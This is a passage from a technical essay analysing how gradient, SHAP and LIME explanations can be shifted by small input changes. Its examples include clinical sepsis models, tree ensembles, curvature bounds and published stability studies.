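where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the features. The score itself changes by about ∇S · δ. An attacker therefore wants a δ that makes Hδ large while ∇S · δ stays close to zero.

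The score S = x₁x₂ from the earlier attack shows how the gradient can change while the score does not. The Hessian of S has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, so the step δ = (0.10, −0.10) changes the gradient by (−0.10, 0.10), from (1.10, 1.00) to (1.00, 1.10). The first-order change in the score is 1.10 × 0.10 − 1.00 × 0.10 = 0.01. The second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, is −0.01 and cancels it exactly, so the score stays the same.

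The rule works only if the Hessian stays nearly constant over the distance moved. In the softplus version of the maximum with β = 100, the rule uses the Hessian at (0.51, 0.49) and predicts that the first feature's gradient will fall by 0.42, but the gradient falls by 0.76 because the curvature increases towards the crease. With a true ReLU, the rule fails because the Hessian is zero on both planes, so the rule predicts no change.

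### What a single neuron can and can't show

A linear score, S = w · x, has a Hessian of zero. Its gradient is w for every input, so no attack can change it. Prediction attacks are different in this respect, since they can succeed against linear models with many features. Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that an explanation attack needs some non-linearity, and they analyse the simplest case, a single neuron:

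S = g(w · x)

Here g is a curved function such as the logistic function. The gradient for feature i is wᵢg′(w · x), and a small change δ alters it by about wᵢ(w · δ)g″(w · x). Dividing the change by the original gradient gives the relative change:

(w · δ) g″(w · x) / g′(w · x)

To make w · δ as large as possible under an L-infinity budget, the attacker moves every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The product then equals ε times the L1 norm of w. If the weights are all the same size and their L2 norm is 1, the L1 norm is √d for d features. That is 2.2 for five features and 388 for the 150,528 values of a colour image, so the same ε has about 170 times as much effect on the image. Ghorbani and colleagues argue on this basis that explanations become more fragile as the number of features grows.

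The growth depends heavily on what is held fixed. An L-infinity budget lets the attacker move every feature by ε, so the L2 size of the change grows as √d. If the budget limited the L2 size instead, w · δ could not exceed the budget, however many features there were. Ghorbani and colleagues also assume that the L2 norm of the input stays fixed. A typical feature then becomes smaller as features are added, so a constant ε becomes a larger fraction of it.

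More seriously, the expression for the relative change doesn't contain i, so every feature's importance grows or shrinks by the same factor. The ranking therefore can't change, and neither can the attributions once they are rescaled to add up to 1, as they are in Ghorbani and colleagues' own experiments. By either measure, a single neuron is perfectly robust, however many features it has. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) also analyses a one-layer model. Its bound on the change in the gradient map depends on the neuron's greatest curvature and the size of its weights, and for integrated gradients also on the distance to the baseline. But this bound limits the distance between two maps, so a map that has only become uniformly brighter still counts as changed.

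Reordering the features takes at least two sets of weights. Consider a network with one hidden layer:

S = Σⱼ vⱼ g(wⱼ · x)

∇S = Σⱼ vⱼ g′(wⱼ · x) wⱼ

The gradient is now a mixture of the hidden units' weight vectors wⱼ, and the input determines how much each one contributes. An attacker can change which features rank highest by altering the input so that one unit contributes more and another less.

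The dimension argument can carry over to this network. Suppose that one unit reads the first half of the features and another reads the second half, both with equal weights of L2 norm 1, and that both start with the same total input. The attacker raises every feature in the first half by ε and lowers every feature in the second half by ε. The effects on the score cancel to first order, but one half of the features gains importance and the other loses it. Each unit's input shifts by ε√(d/2), which is 2.2ε for ten features and 274ε for the colour image. This example shows that reordering can become easier with more features, but it may not in real networks, which needn't be arranged this way.

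### Logistic regression

Logistic regression, which hospitals have used for decades, is a single neuron. It adds up the weighted features to get the log-odds, z = w · x + b, and converts them into a risk, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The gradient of the risk is p(1 − p)wᵢ and the gradient of the log-odds is wᵢ. Both gradients rank the features by the size of their weights, so no change to a patient's record can alter the ranking.

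If an attack moved the sepsis patient's risk from 71% to 52%, p(1 − p) would rise from 0.206 to 0.250. Every gradient would increase by about 21%, and lactate would keep its place in the ranking. But the ranking is the same for every patient, so although it explains the model, it doesn't explain why this woman's risk is high.

Gradient times input does differ between patients, because it ranks features by wᵢxᵢ, and an attack can change it. But a change to one feature alters only that feature's wᵢxᵢ, by wᵢδᵢ, and adding more features to the model doesn't magnify this. Suppose that the values are in standard deviations from the average patient and that the attacker may move each by 0.10:

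| Feature | Weight | Value | Contribution to log-odds | Range the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.20 | 1.12 to 1.28 |
| Vasopressor dose | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.12 | 1.05 to 1.19 |
| Heart rate | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.12 to 0.18 |

The attacker can rank vasopressor dose above lactate by lowering lactate and raising the dose, which lowers the predicted risk by only about 0.2 percentage points. The attacker can't move heart rate close to the top of the ranking. In general, an attack on this kind of explanation can reorder features that were nearly tied, but it can't make a trivial feature look decisive unless the attacker can change the inputs by a large amount. Integrated gradients behave the same way, because for a single neuron they rank features by wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where x′ is the baseline.

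These conclusions hold only if each measurement enters the sum separately. If the analyst adds a product such as lactate times age, the log-odds are no longer linear in the original measurements, and the slope for lactate depends on age.

### Curvature of the surface of equal output

The Hessian can overstate fragility because it includes changes in the gradient that an attacker can't cause without changing the output. The single neuron's Hessian usually isn't zero, but if g always increases, two inputs with the same output must have the same w · x and therefore the same gradient.

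Dombrowski and colleagues look only at inputs that share the same output. These inputs form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. Explanations can change while the output stays constant only if the surface bends. Curvature measures how fast the perpendicular turns along the surface. For a circle of radius r it is 1/r, so a tighter bend has a higher curvature. In many dimensions, a surface can bend differently in different directions, and the relevant quantity is the curvature of the sharpest bend, |λmax|.

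Their theorem concerns the gradient rescaled to length 1, n(x) = ∇S(x)/‖∇S(x)‖, which preserves the relative importance of the features. For two nearby inputs p and q with the same output,

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λmax| · d(p, q) ≤ βC · d(p, q)

Here d(p, q) is the length of the shortest route from p to q along the surface, β is the sharpness of the softplus units, and C is a constant that depends on the weights. The explanation can change by at most the sharpest bend multiplied by the distance travelled. The theorem requires a softplus network, a connected piece of surface around p, and a minimum gradient length on that piece.

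The proof first bounds H, the Hessian of the whole network. The second derivative of softplus is at most β/4, so H is at most β times a number calculated from the network's weights. The curvature in a direction u along the surface is uᵀHu/‖∇S‖, up to sign. (For a single neuron, u is perpendicular to w, so the curvature is zero, as expected.) The gradient has a minimum length, so this quotient is bounded. Finally, the proof adds up the turns along the shortest route.

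The gradient's length in the denominator means that, for the same Hessian, the explanation's direction is least stable where the score is nearly flat.

The softplus version of the maximum function bends most sharply on the crease, where its curvature is 0.71β. The table compares the theorem's limit with the actual change between (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51).

| Version | Output at both points | Gradient at (0.51, 0.49) | Sharpest bend | Limit on change in n | Actual change in n |
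|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | (1, 0) | infinite | none | 1.41 |
| β = 100 | 0.51 | (0.88, 0.12) | 71 | 2.22 | 1.21 |
| β = 10 | 0.57 | (0.55, 0.45) | 7.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| β = 1 | 1.19 | (0.505, 0.495) | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The limit is almost exact for the two gentler versions, but it is useless for β = 100, because two arrows of length 1 can never differ by more than 2. Smoothing also makes the function's output less accurate, as the output column shows. With β = 1, the function returns 1.19 where the true maximum is 0.51, so its stable gradient belongs to a noticeably different function.

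Dombrowski and colleagues also point out that d(p, q), the distance between two inputs along the surface, can be large even when the straight-line distance is small. This can happen where the surface is strongly curved, as with two points on opposite sides of a hairpin bend. A change too small to see may then allow a large change in the explanation.

The theorem gives an upper limit, so it shows that low curvature guarantees stable gradients but not that high curvature makes an attack succeed. In a deep network, C contains products of the weight norms of all the layers and can be enormous, so the limit may well be too loose to be useful for a real image network. The theorem also covers only the gradient method. Dombrowski and colleagues expect a similar result for methods such as LRP, because their attack worked on those too, but they leave the proof to future work.

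Ghorbani and colleagues propose another limit on how fast the gradient can change, though they describe the calculation as suggestive rather than conclusive. It multiplies together one factor per layer, which is the squared norm of the layer's weights times the fastest rate at which g′ can change. In a linear layer g′ is constant, so that layer's factor is zero and so is the whole product. The last layer before softmax is normally linear, so the formula would imply that the gradient of almost any classifier never changes. The formula wrongly assumes that the Lipschitz constant of a product (the fastest rate at which it can change) is the product of the individual constants, which is false even for x times x. Dombrowski and colleagues' proof adds up a term for each layer instead, and doesn't have this problem.

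### Do the two kinds of attack push in the same direction?

For a single neuron, the input change that most alters the gradient also most alters the score. In the network with one hidden layer, these two changes usually point in different directions. Ghorbani and colleagues work out the case where the hidden units' weight vectors are perpendicular to one another. The gradient changes fastest along one unit's weight vector, while the score changes fastest along the gradient, which combines all the units. If the units contribute equally to the gradient, the angle between these directions is 45° for two units and 84° for a hundred.

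Ghorbani and colleagues then measured the angle between the gradient and the first singular vector of the Hessian, the direction in which a small step changes the gradient most. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a retrained softplus version of their network, the angles ranged from about 30° to 150°. For influence functions, on the 200 flower images, the range was about 75° to 105°. They conclude that the directions are "generally orthogonal", and that this is why an attack can change the explanation without changing the prediction.

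The range of angles for saliency maps is wider than that conclusion suggests. For some images, the direction that most changes the explanation largely coincides with the one that most changes the score. At 30°, a step in the first direction changes the score at 87% of the fastest possible rate. The same is true at 150°, because a singular vector can point either way. By comparison, two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image are nearly always between 87° and 93° apart.

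But an attack doesn't need them to be perpendicular. To keep one score constant to first order, the attacker has to avoid movement along only one direction out of 3,072. Keeping the scores of all ten classes constant rules out at most ten. The attacker can combine the more than 3,000 directions that remain, and the attack works if the gradient changes quickly enough in any of them. This seems to be a better explanation of why the label is so easy to preserve than the angle of the single most fragile direction. With a table of five features, keeping one score constant leaves only four directions, though these may still be enough.

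### Is the explanation at fault, or the network?

Both gradients of the maximum function are correct, because the output depends only on x₁ at (0.51, 0.49) and only on x₂ at (0.49, 0.51). One can therefore argue that the saliency map is faithful and the network is fragile, since the features it depends on change abruptly between nearly identical inputs. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* makes this argument and recommends changing how networks are trained rather than inventing new explanation methods. Dombrowski and colleagues also attribute the fragility to the network's curvature, but they smooth the explanation instead of changing the network.

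Some evidence suggests that the quality of a network's gradients depends on how it was trained. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020) reviewed several studies in which networks that resist prediction attacks also have gradients that look more sensible to people. They then tested the converse by training networks to have gradients resembling the saliency maps of a robust network. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results, for an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 4 on the 0 to 255 scale.

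| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under prediction attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0% | 0.7% |
| Penalty on large gradients for all classes | 85.4% | 32.3% |
| Gradients matched to scrambled maps | 85.7% | 29.2% |
| Gradients matched to real maps | 85.7% | 46.6% |
| Trained on attacked images | 90.3% | 59.4% |

Matching real maps helped much more than matching the same maps with their pixels scrambled, so smaller gradients can't account for the whole improvement. However, the real maps came from a network trained on attacked images, and that network may have passed on some of its robustness through them. Noack and colleagues also measured how well predictions, not explanations, withstood attack. A shorter gradient makes the score harder to change but can make the gradient's direction easier to turn, so a result for predictions may not hold for explanations.

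*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) connects fragile explanations to curvature more directly. It uses a theorem in which the training loss's curvature with respect to the network's weights limits the loss's curvature with respect to the input. If so, fragile explanations are partly a by-product of training and not unavoidable in the task. The paper splits the Hessian into a part built from the network's first derivatives and a part containing its second derivatives, and treats the second part as negligible. That is reasonable for the loss of a network that fits its data well, because the second part is multiplied by the remaining error. But how far a saliency map of the score moves depends on those second derivatives, which can be large even when the error is small.

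Even if the network is to blame, a correct map may not be a useful one. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that an explanation has to remain roughly constant around an input if it is to be valid there. If it does, a user can also treat it as a simple stand-in for the model nearby. To measure this, they search a small region around the input for the largest value of

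‖a(x) − a(x′)‖₂ / ‖x − x′‖₂

where a is the explanation and x′ is another input in the region. For the gradient of the maximum function, the ratio is 50 between the two points in the example, and it grows without limit for pairs closer to the crease. With β = 1 it is only 0.5. In one of their image tests, a ResNet gave a photograph of a bull mastiff a probability of 0.7308, and an almost indistinguishable version 0.7307, but the gradient maps were remarkably different. They ran this search on only a few photographs because of the computing cost, so it isn't an estimate of how often such cases occur.

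Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that a robust explanation may not be the right goal when the model isn't robust. They imagine an image classifier that relies on both the object and background noise, with the relevant noise varying from image to image. An engineer debugging the classifier needs to see the noise in the explanation, because it affected the output. Someone who wants to learn about the object needs only the features the model uses consistently, and for that purpose the explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

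I find this distinction persuasive, but a stable explanation can still be useless. An explanation that gave every feature the same importance for every input would be perfectly robust. Too much smoothing also spreads importance too evenly. At (0.9, 0.1), the softplus gradient with β = 1 is (0.69, 0.31), although x₂ would have to rise by 0.8 before it affected the true maximum. With β = 10, x₁ gets almost all the credit there, and the two features get nearly equal credit close to the tie, as they also do under SHAP. That is probably what most users would want to know.

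The right amount of smoothing depends on how large a difference the user regards as meaningful. An engineer may care about the exact slope at one input, but for a doctor, a meaningful difference has to be larger than the measurement error. If repeating a blood test could move the patient across a crease, the doctor can't tell which side her true values are on, and an explanation that is exactly right for the recorded values may be wrong for the true ones.

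## How stable are SHAP and LIME on tables of data, including clinical ones?

Analysts usually explain models of clinical tables with SHAP or LIME, and neither method uses the slope of the score. SHAP compares the model's outputs with and without each feature. In the earlier example, f(x) = max(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (0.51, 0.49), the output is 0.51 with only the first feature, 0.49 with only the second, and 0.51 with both. The first feature adds 0.51 if it comes first in the ordering and 0.02 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.265. The second feature adds 0.49 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.245.

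At (0.49, 0.51), the values are 0.245 and 0.265. The order has flipped, as it did with the gradient, but each value has changed by only 0.02, whereas each component of the gradient changed by 1. On a bar chart, the two bars would look almost equal both times, but a screen that shows only the top feature would switch from one feature to the other.

LIME fits a linear model to the outputs at many points around the input, so it averages over the crease too. Suppose it draws these points from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each feature and weights them equally. With enough points, its coefficients at (0.51, 0.49) are about 0.56 and 0.44, and they swap at (0.49, 0.51). With a standard deviation of 0.01, the coefficients at (0.51, 0.49) are about 0.92 and 0.08, much closer to the gradient. LIME's stability therefore depends on how wide a neighbourhood the user chooses.

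### How far can SHAP values move?

A function has a Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance moved. For the maximum function, L is 1. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, used this constant to limit the change in Shapley values. For d features and two inputs x and x′,

‖a(x) − a(x′)‖₂ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖x − x′‖₂

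The proof uses the fact that SHAP fills in the missing features with the same reference values for both inputs, so the filled-in inputs are no further apart than x and x′. The model's output for any subset of features therefore changes by at most L‖x − x′‖₂. A feature's contribution to a subset is the difference between two such outputs, so it changes by at most 2L‖x − x′‖₂. The feature's Shapley value is an average of these contributions, so the same bound applies to it. Across all d features, the L2 norm of the change is at most √d times this bound.

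In the example above, the limit is 0.08 and the actual change is 0.028.

A limit on the model's slope is enough to keep SHAP values stable, but gradient maps are stable only if the slope itself changes slowly. The curvature that makes gradient maps fragile is therefore not enough to allow large changes in a neural network's SHAP values.

The limit also applies to the invented attack on the sepsis patient's record. Suppose the reference patients have an average risk of 20%, so that her SHAP values add up to 51 percentage points. The attack then changed those values by 0.22 in the L2 norm, for an input change of 0.15 standard deviations. With five features, this is possible under the limit only if the model's risk somewhere changes by at least 32 percentage points per standard deviation. The logistic regression with weights of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 never exceeds 28. The attack is conceivable against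 a neural network, but only one whose risk changes that steeply.

The limit applies to the size of the change, not the order of the features, so nearly tied features can still swap ranks. It also uses the steepest slope anywhere, and Lin and colleagues describe it as overly conservative in many cases. They trained networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower L. The Shapley values of these networks changed less under small input changes, both on a table of wine measurements and on MNIST.

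The conditional version of SHAP has a weaker guarantee, because a small change to the known features also changes the values it fills in for the missing ones. Lin and colleagues replace L with L + 2BM, where B is the largest possible output and M limits how fast the distribution of the missing features can shift as the known ones change. For normally distributed data, M rises with correlation. For two standardised blood tests with a correlation of 0.9, their formula gives M = 1.54. In a risk model, where B is 1, this adds about 3.1 to L. That is roughly ten times the steepness the sepsis attack needed, so the guarantee is nearly useless for strongly correlated tests.

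### Why decision trees escape the limit

All of this assumes that L exists, and for a decision tree it doesn't. Consider a score built from two kidney measures, creatinine and blood urea nitrogen, both in milligrams per decilitre:

score = [creatinine > 1.5] + [urea nitrogen > 40]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it's false. A patient with a creatinine of 1.51 and a urea nitrogen of 39 has a score of 1. Creatinine gets all the credit for the difference between her score and that of a healthy reference patient, which is 0. If her values change to 1.49 and 41, her score is still 1, but urea nitrogen gets all the credit.

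Creatinine values of 1.5001 and 1.4999 give scores that differ by 1, and the gap stays the same as the values move closer together, so no finite L can bound the change in score per unit change in creatinine. Like the logistic regression, this score is a sum with one term for each test, but its terms are step functions, so an attacker can do more than reorder near ties with small changes to the inputs.

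A doctor might not mind in this case, since both explanations point to the kidneys. But the same arithmetic applies if the second test is heart rate, and then the two explanations would not both point to the kidneys.

Pala and García-Cuesta (2024), in *Combination of Weak Learners eXplanations to Improve Random Forest eXplicability Robustness*, give a similar example with a decision tree that splits on a car's year and mileage. Two cars get the same label, but SHAP attributes one result entirely to the year and the other entirely to the mileage. They say SHAP values stay constant as long as the input follows the same branch of the tree.

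That isn't always true, and the exception helps an attacker. Suppose a tree predicts a risk of 10% when lactate is 2 or below. When lactate is above 2, it predicts 90% if creatinine exceeds 1.5 and 30% otherwise. A patient with a lactate of 1.5 has a predicted risk of 10% whatever her creatinine is. The table shows her SHAP values, in percentage points, against a reference patient with a lactate of 3 and a creatinine of 1.0.

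| Her creatinine | Her risk | SHAP value of lactate | SHAP value of creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49 | 10% | −20 | 0 |
| 1.51 | 10% | −50 | +30 |

The tree doesn't use this patient's creatinine to make its prediction. But SHAP also runs the model on a mixture of her creatinine and the reference patient's lactate, and for that mixture the output depends on whether creatinine is above or below 1.5. An attacker can therefore change the explanation by moving her creatinine slightly across 1.5, which can't affect the prediction.

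Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, prove that interventional SHAP values are constant within each box of a grid formed by the trees' thresholds. The SHAP values can jump when an input feature crosses a threshold, even one on a branch that the patient never reaches.

Most clinical models use many trees, which makes the jumps smaller. A random forest averages its trees' outputs, and Pala and García-Cuesta show that the forest's SHAP values are the averages of the trees' SHAP values. If a forest has 100 trees like the two-test score, with creatinine thresholds spread evenly between 1.3 and 1.7, a change from 1.51 to 1.49 crosses about five of those thresholds, so creatinine loses about 0.05 of its credit instead of all of it. Pala and García-Cuesta also mapped the SHAP values around a point on four datasets, and the values changed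 more gradually for forests than for single trees.

This softening depends on the trees splitting at different thresholds. If most trees split a laboratory value at the same natural cut-off, their jumps coincide and add up. Boosted ensembles such as XGBoost also sum their trees' outputs instead of averaging them, so one tree with a large output can still cause a large jump.

### Explanations that change when the record doesn't

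A change in an explanation is evidence of sensitivity to the input only if it is larger than the change from rerunning the method on the same input. TreeSHAP computes exact values, so it returns the same numbers every time for the same trees, reference patients and record. KernelSHAP and LIME draw random samples, so their results vary between runs.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measured this variation for a random forest that predicts income from census data. The study explained the predictions for 120 people several times, with 1,500 feature subsets per KernelSHAP run and 5,000 random variations per LIME run. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats than KernelSHAP. Patel also re-encoded age in six ways, and in four of them LIME's attribution for age changed no more than it did in a rerun. Without the reruns, those four changes would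 have looked like effects of the encoding.

The choice of reference patients also matters. In *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a small neural network to predict death in hospital from 21 measurements in MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. They explained its predictions for 13,476 patients with DeepExplainer, a version of SHAP for neural networks. They repeated this 100 times, drawing a new random sample of reference patients each time, and then tried larger samples.

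With 100 reference patients, the number suggested in the SHAP software's documentation, age's attribution had a typical standard deviation of about 11 percentage points of risk. This comes from dividing the variance summed over all the patients, 153, by the number of patients and taking the square root. With 1,000 reference patients, the standard deviation falls to about 3 points. For lactate, the standard deviations are about 4 and 1.5 points. This is a lot of variation for a quantity that a screen might display to one decimal place.

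Yuan and colleagues also ranked features by their importance across all patients. They scored agreement between rankings by checking which neighbouring pairs stayed together in the same order, with 1 for identical rankings. The average score rose from 0.43 with 100 reference patients to 0.64 with 1,000. The top and bottom quarters of the ranking were more stable than the middle. Because the ranking is for the whole group, we can't tell from it how often a single patient's list changed.

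Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much explanations varied when they retrained the model but kept SHAP's random choices fixed, and when they kept the model fixed but drew new reference data. On their two small datasets, one with 392 diabetes records, retraining caused most of the variation. On a census dataset of about 46,000 people, the trained models were more alike, and SHAP's sampling caused most of the variation. Explanations were less stable for neural networks than for tree models.

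The distance between two explanations was often small even when their top features differed. In the diabetes data, the features ranked third to fifth were nearly tied, so slight fluctuations changed which of them made the list. Hwang and colleagues compared the top-feature lists with random shuffles of a common ranking, and the real lists often disagreed almost as much as the shuffled ones. When the model was confident, with a predicted probability above 90% or below 10%, the SHAP values fluctuated less, but they were also smaller, so their order still changed.

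*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) points out that retraining a tree-based model on slightly different data can also produce substantially different trees, and with them different attributions.

One popular version of TreeSHAP, called path-dependent, can give different explanations for two models that make identical predictions. It estimates the prediction without a feature from the number of training patients who went down each branch, rather than from a set of reference patients. Filom and colleagues built two trees that compute the same function, and the top-ranked feature differed for a sizeable share of the data.

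A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose that half of all patients have high creatinine, half have high urea nitrogen, and 40% have both. A tree returns 1 for patients with both and 0 for everyone else. For a patient with both, whichever test the tree checks first gets a SHAP value of 0.45, and the other gets 0.15. Checking them in the opposite order reverses the ranking without changing any prediction. Interventional SHAP gives each test 0.30 in both trees, because it depends only on the model's outputs.

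A hospital can make its explanations repeatable by fixing the model, the reference patients and the random seed, but a different feature could still have ranked first with another reasonable choice of reference patients.

### Random noise on clinical tables

In *Explainability in action*, Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) tested the stability of LIME and TreeSHAP explanations on four public health datasets. They trained a 100-tree random forest on each dataset and explained its predictions with both methods, then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every feature and explained the predictions again. Their robustness score is the change in the attributions, summed over the features and averaged over the patients. Lower scores mean more stable explanations.

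| Dataset | Records | Features | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean section | 26,284 | 24 | 0.0477 | 0.0002 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1,151 | 19 | 0.0428 | 0.0132 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 30 | 0.0422 | 0.0078 |
| Early diabetes | 520 | 16 | 0.0672 | 0.0002 |

SHAP looks very stable. Even in its worst case, on the retinopathy data, noise changed a patient's SHAP values by an average total of 1.3 percentage points across 19 features. But the change varied widely between patients, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. One would expect this from a forest, because noise causes jumps for patients close to a threshold and changes nothing for those far from any.

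I think we can learn very little from the two scores of 0.0002. Many features in those datasets are codes, such as 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". A tree normally splits such a feature near 0.5, and noise of 0.01 practically never moves a value across that split. The same is true of an age in whole years and a split at 47.5. The noise barely affected the forest's decisions on these tables, so it could hardly have changed the explanations.

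LIME's higher scores are also hard to interpret because its own sampling can contribute to them. Each score compares one explanation from before the noise was added with one from after. Patel's reruns suggest that the contribution from sampling could be large. LIME's coefficients also may not be on the same scale as SHAP values, so the columns don't show how many times more stable SHAP is.

On the retinopathy data, the class implied by LIME's linear model matched the forest's prediction for only 54% of the patients. A coin toss would match about as often in a two-class problem, so LIME's stability there hardly matters.

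Qureshi and colleagues also tested TabNet, a neural network for tables that selects features as it makes each prediction. On the breast cancer data, its explanations had a nearly perfect robustness score (0.0000 after rounding), but it classified only 43% of the cases correctly.

They also used Anchors, which explains a prediction with a rule the patient satisfies, but one of their examples looks like an error. For one patient, the rule required an age of at most 47.5 before the noise and above 58 after it. Noise of 0.01 can't change a patient's age by more than ten years, so something else must have differed between the two runs. The example is therefore poor evidence that noise makes the rules unstable.

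They acknowledge the main limitation, which is that the noise ignores which codes are valid for each category and which values are possible in a living patient. The scores therefore measure numerical sensitivity and not stability under realistic clinical variation. Noise of the same size is trivial for an age in years and enormous for a measurement that runs from 0 to 0.05.

In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) instead scale the noise to each value when testing tree models on business data. Their stability index also gives the top features more weight. In medicine, though, the same percentage change can matter more for one measurement than for another. One per cent of a creatinine of 1.5 is negligible, but one per cent of a body temperature of 37 °C is 0.37 °C, which a nurse would notice.

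In the preprint *Decision-Calibrated Explainable AI for Reliability-Aware Clinical Predictions*, which has not been peer reviewed, Adejumobi and Adeniya (2026) used records much closer to the sepsis example. They trained three types of model on MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, to predict death in hospital. They then randomly perturbed 1,000 cases and measured how consistent the predictions and attributions were. They wanted to use this consistency to decide whether a doctor should accept a prediction, treat it with caution or set it aside.

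For logistic regression, more stable cases were also more accurate. XGBoost's predictions were often stable even when they were wrong, and the neural network's unstable attributions didn't reliably indicate a mistake. These results undermine the idea that a stable explanation is evidence that a prediction is correct. They don't measure how far a deliberate change could shift the explanation.

### Searching for the worst change

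Random noise can miss a change that an attacker would find. For the patient with a creatinine of 1.51 and a urea nitrogen of 39, noise shifts the credit between the tests only if it lowers creatinine by at least 0.01 and raises urea nitrogen by more than 1. If the noise has standard deviations of 0.02 and 2, this happens about 10% of the time. If ten features must each move at least half a standard deviation in the right direction, the chance drops to about 1 in 130,000. An attacker who knows the thresholds can make either change on the first attempt.

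In an early search of this kind on tables, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained random forests on standard public datasets and explained the predictions with LIME and SHAP. For each test record, they searched for the nearby input that maximised their ratio of explanation change to distance. The explanations have no usable derivative, so they used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to choose the next input. Each search could try only 40 inputs because LIME and SHAP were slow.

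In one example, from a dataset of Boston house prices, the search found two almost identical records with considerably different explanations. From all their experiments, including those on images, they concluded that methods like LIME and SHAP were more prone to instability than gradient-based ones.

Their measure probably explains much of the apparent contradiction with the Lipschitz limit. If LIME gives two different explanations for the same record, the difference between explanations doesn't shrink as the inputs get closer, so dividing it by the distance between inputs can make the ratio arbitrarily large. Pala and García-Cuesta point out that the same happens with forests even when the SHAP values are exact. Two records on either side of a threshold can be almost identical while their explanations differ by a fixed amount. The ratio then mainly reflects how close the search came to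 a threshold, and it can be enormous even when the change in the explanation is too small to matter.

Pala and García-Cuesta instead average the ratio over an even grid of nearby inputs that keep the same prediction. This average reflects ordinary variation more fairly, but it is the wrong measure for an attack, because the attacker needs only one bad input. A better measure for attacks would be the largest change in the explanation within a fixed budget, without dividing by the distance.

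The search by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola is close to an explanation attack on a table, but the objective they maximised doesn't require the predicted class to stay the same. They also didn't try to move a chosen feature up or down the feature ranking. Better-known work on misleading these methods, such as *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), alters the model instead of the record.

A direct attack on TreeSHAP looks feasible for a short table, though I infer this from the grid of boxes and not from a published result. Suppose each of the sepsis patient's five values has four thresholds within reach. These thresholds divide each feature's reachable range into five intervals, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 boxes. The attacker can run TreeSHAP on one record from each box, discard those with a different predicted class, and keep the one whose explanation has changed most. Because the explanation is constant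 within each box, no other change within the budget can do better.

With thirty features there would be about 10²¹ boxes, too many to check, so the attacker would have to try promising combinations and might miss the worst one. The order of the steps can also matter. If the two-test score predicts "high risk" from 1 upwards, lowering the creatinine first takes the score to 0 and changes the label. To keep the label, the attacker has to raise the urea nitrogen first, which takes the score to 2, and then lower the creatinine.

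## What counts as a small change to a patient's record?

The clinical examples so far have assumed a limit on the attacker's changes, such as 0.10 standard deviations for each value. For photographs, researchers base the limit on what a viewer would not notice. A patient's record needs a different standard, which depends on whether the attacker changes a diagnosis, a blood test result or a value that software filled in.

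### What a model receives

Many health-record models take each visit as an unordered set of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. The set is usually represented as a long row of ones and zeros, with a one for every code present. In the data used in *SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024), the average patient had 66 codes over five visits. Coding systems contain thousands of codes, so nearly every entry in such a row is zero.

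Models for intensive care often read measurements over time instead. In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) arranged each stay in MIMIC-III as a grid of 19 measurements by 48 hours. Six of the measurements were vital signs, such as heart rate, and 13 were laboratory tests, such as lactate and creatinine. Hospitals don't draw blood every hour, so many cells start out empty. Sun and colleagues filled them with the patient's average for that measurement. They also replaced outliers, cut long stays to the last 48 hours, padded short ones with a placeholder, and rescaled each measurement to a range of 0 to 1.

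Filling the gaps makes it harder to say how much an attacker has changed. Suppose a patient has three lactate readings in 48 hours, 2.0, 4.0 and 6.0, and their average, 4.0, fills the other 45 cells of the hourly grid. If someone edits the last reading to 6.3, the average rises to 4.1, so one edit to the record changes 46 cells. An attack that works directly on the grid can also raise one filled-in value and lower the next, which no edit to the readings could do.

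### Why "too small to see" doesn't apply

Whether a change to a patient's record counts as small depends on whether the new value looks odd for that patient. Anyone can tell a creatinine of 1.5 from one of 1.6, but a doctor who sees only the altered record doesn't have the original value to compare. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) points out that recognising an altered table takes expertise in the subject, whereas anyone can judge whether two pictures look alike.

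This may be one reason there is much less research on tables. In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 studies and found that about 90% of the work on adversarial attacks concerned deep learning on images. They attribute this focus on images to the definition of an attack as a change that preserves how the data look.

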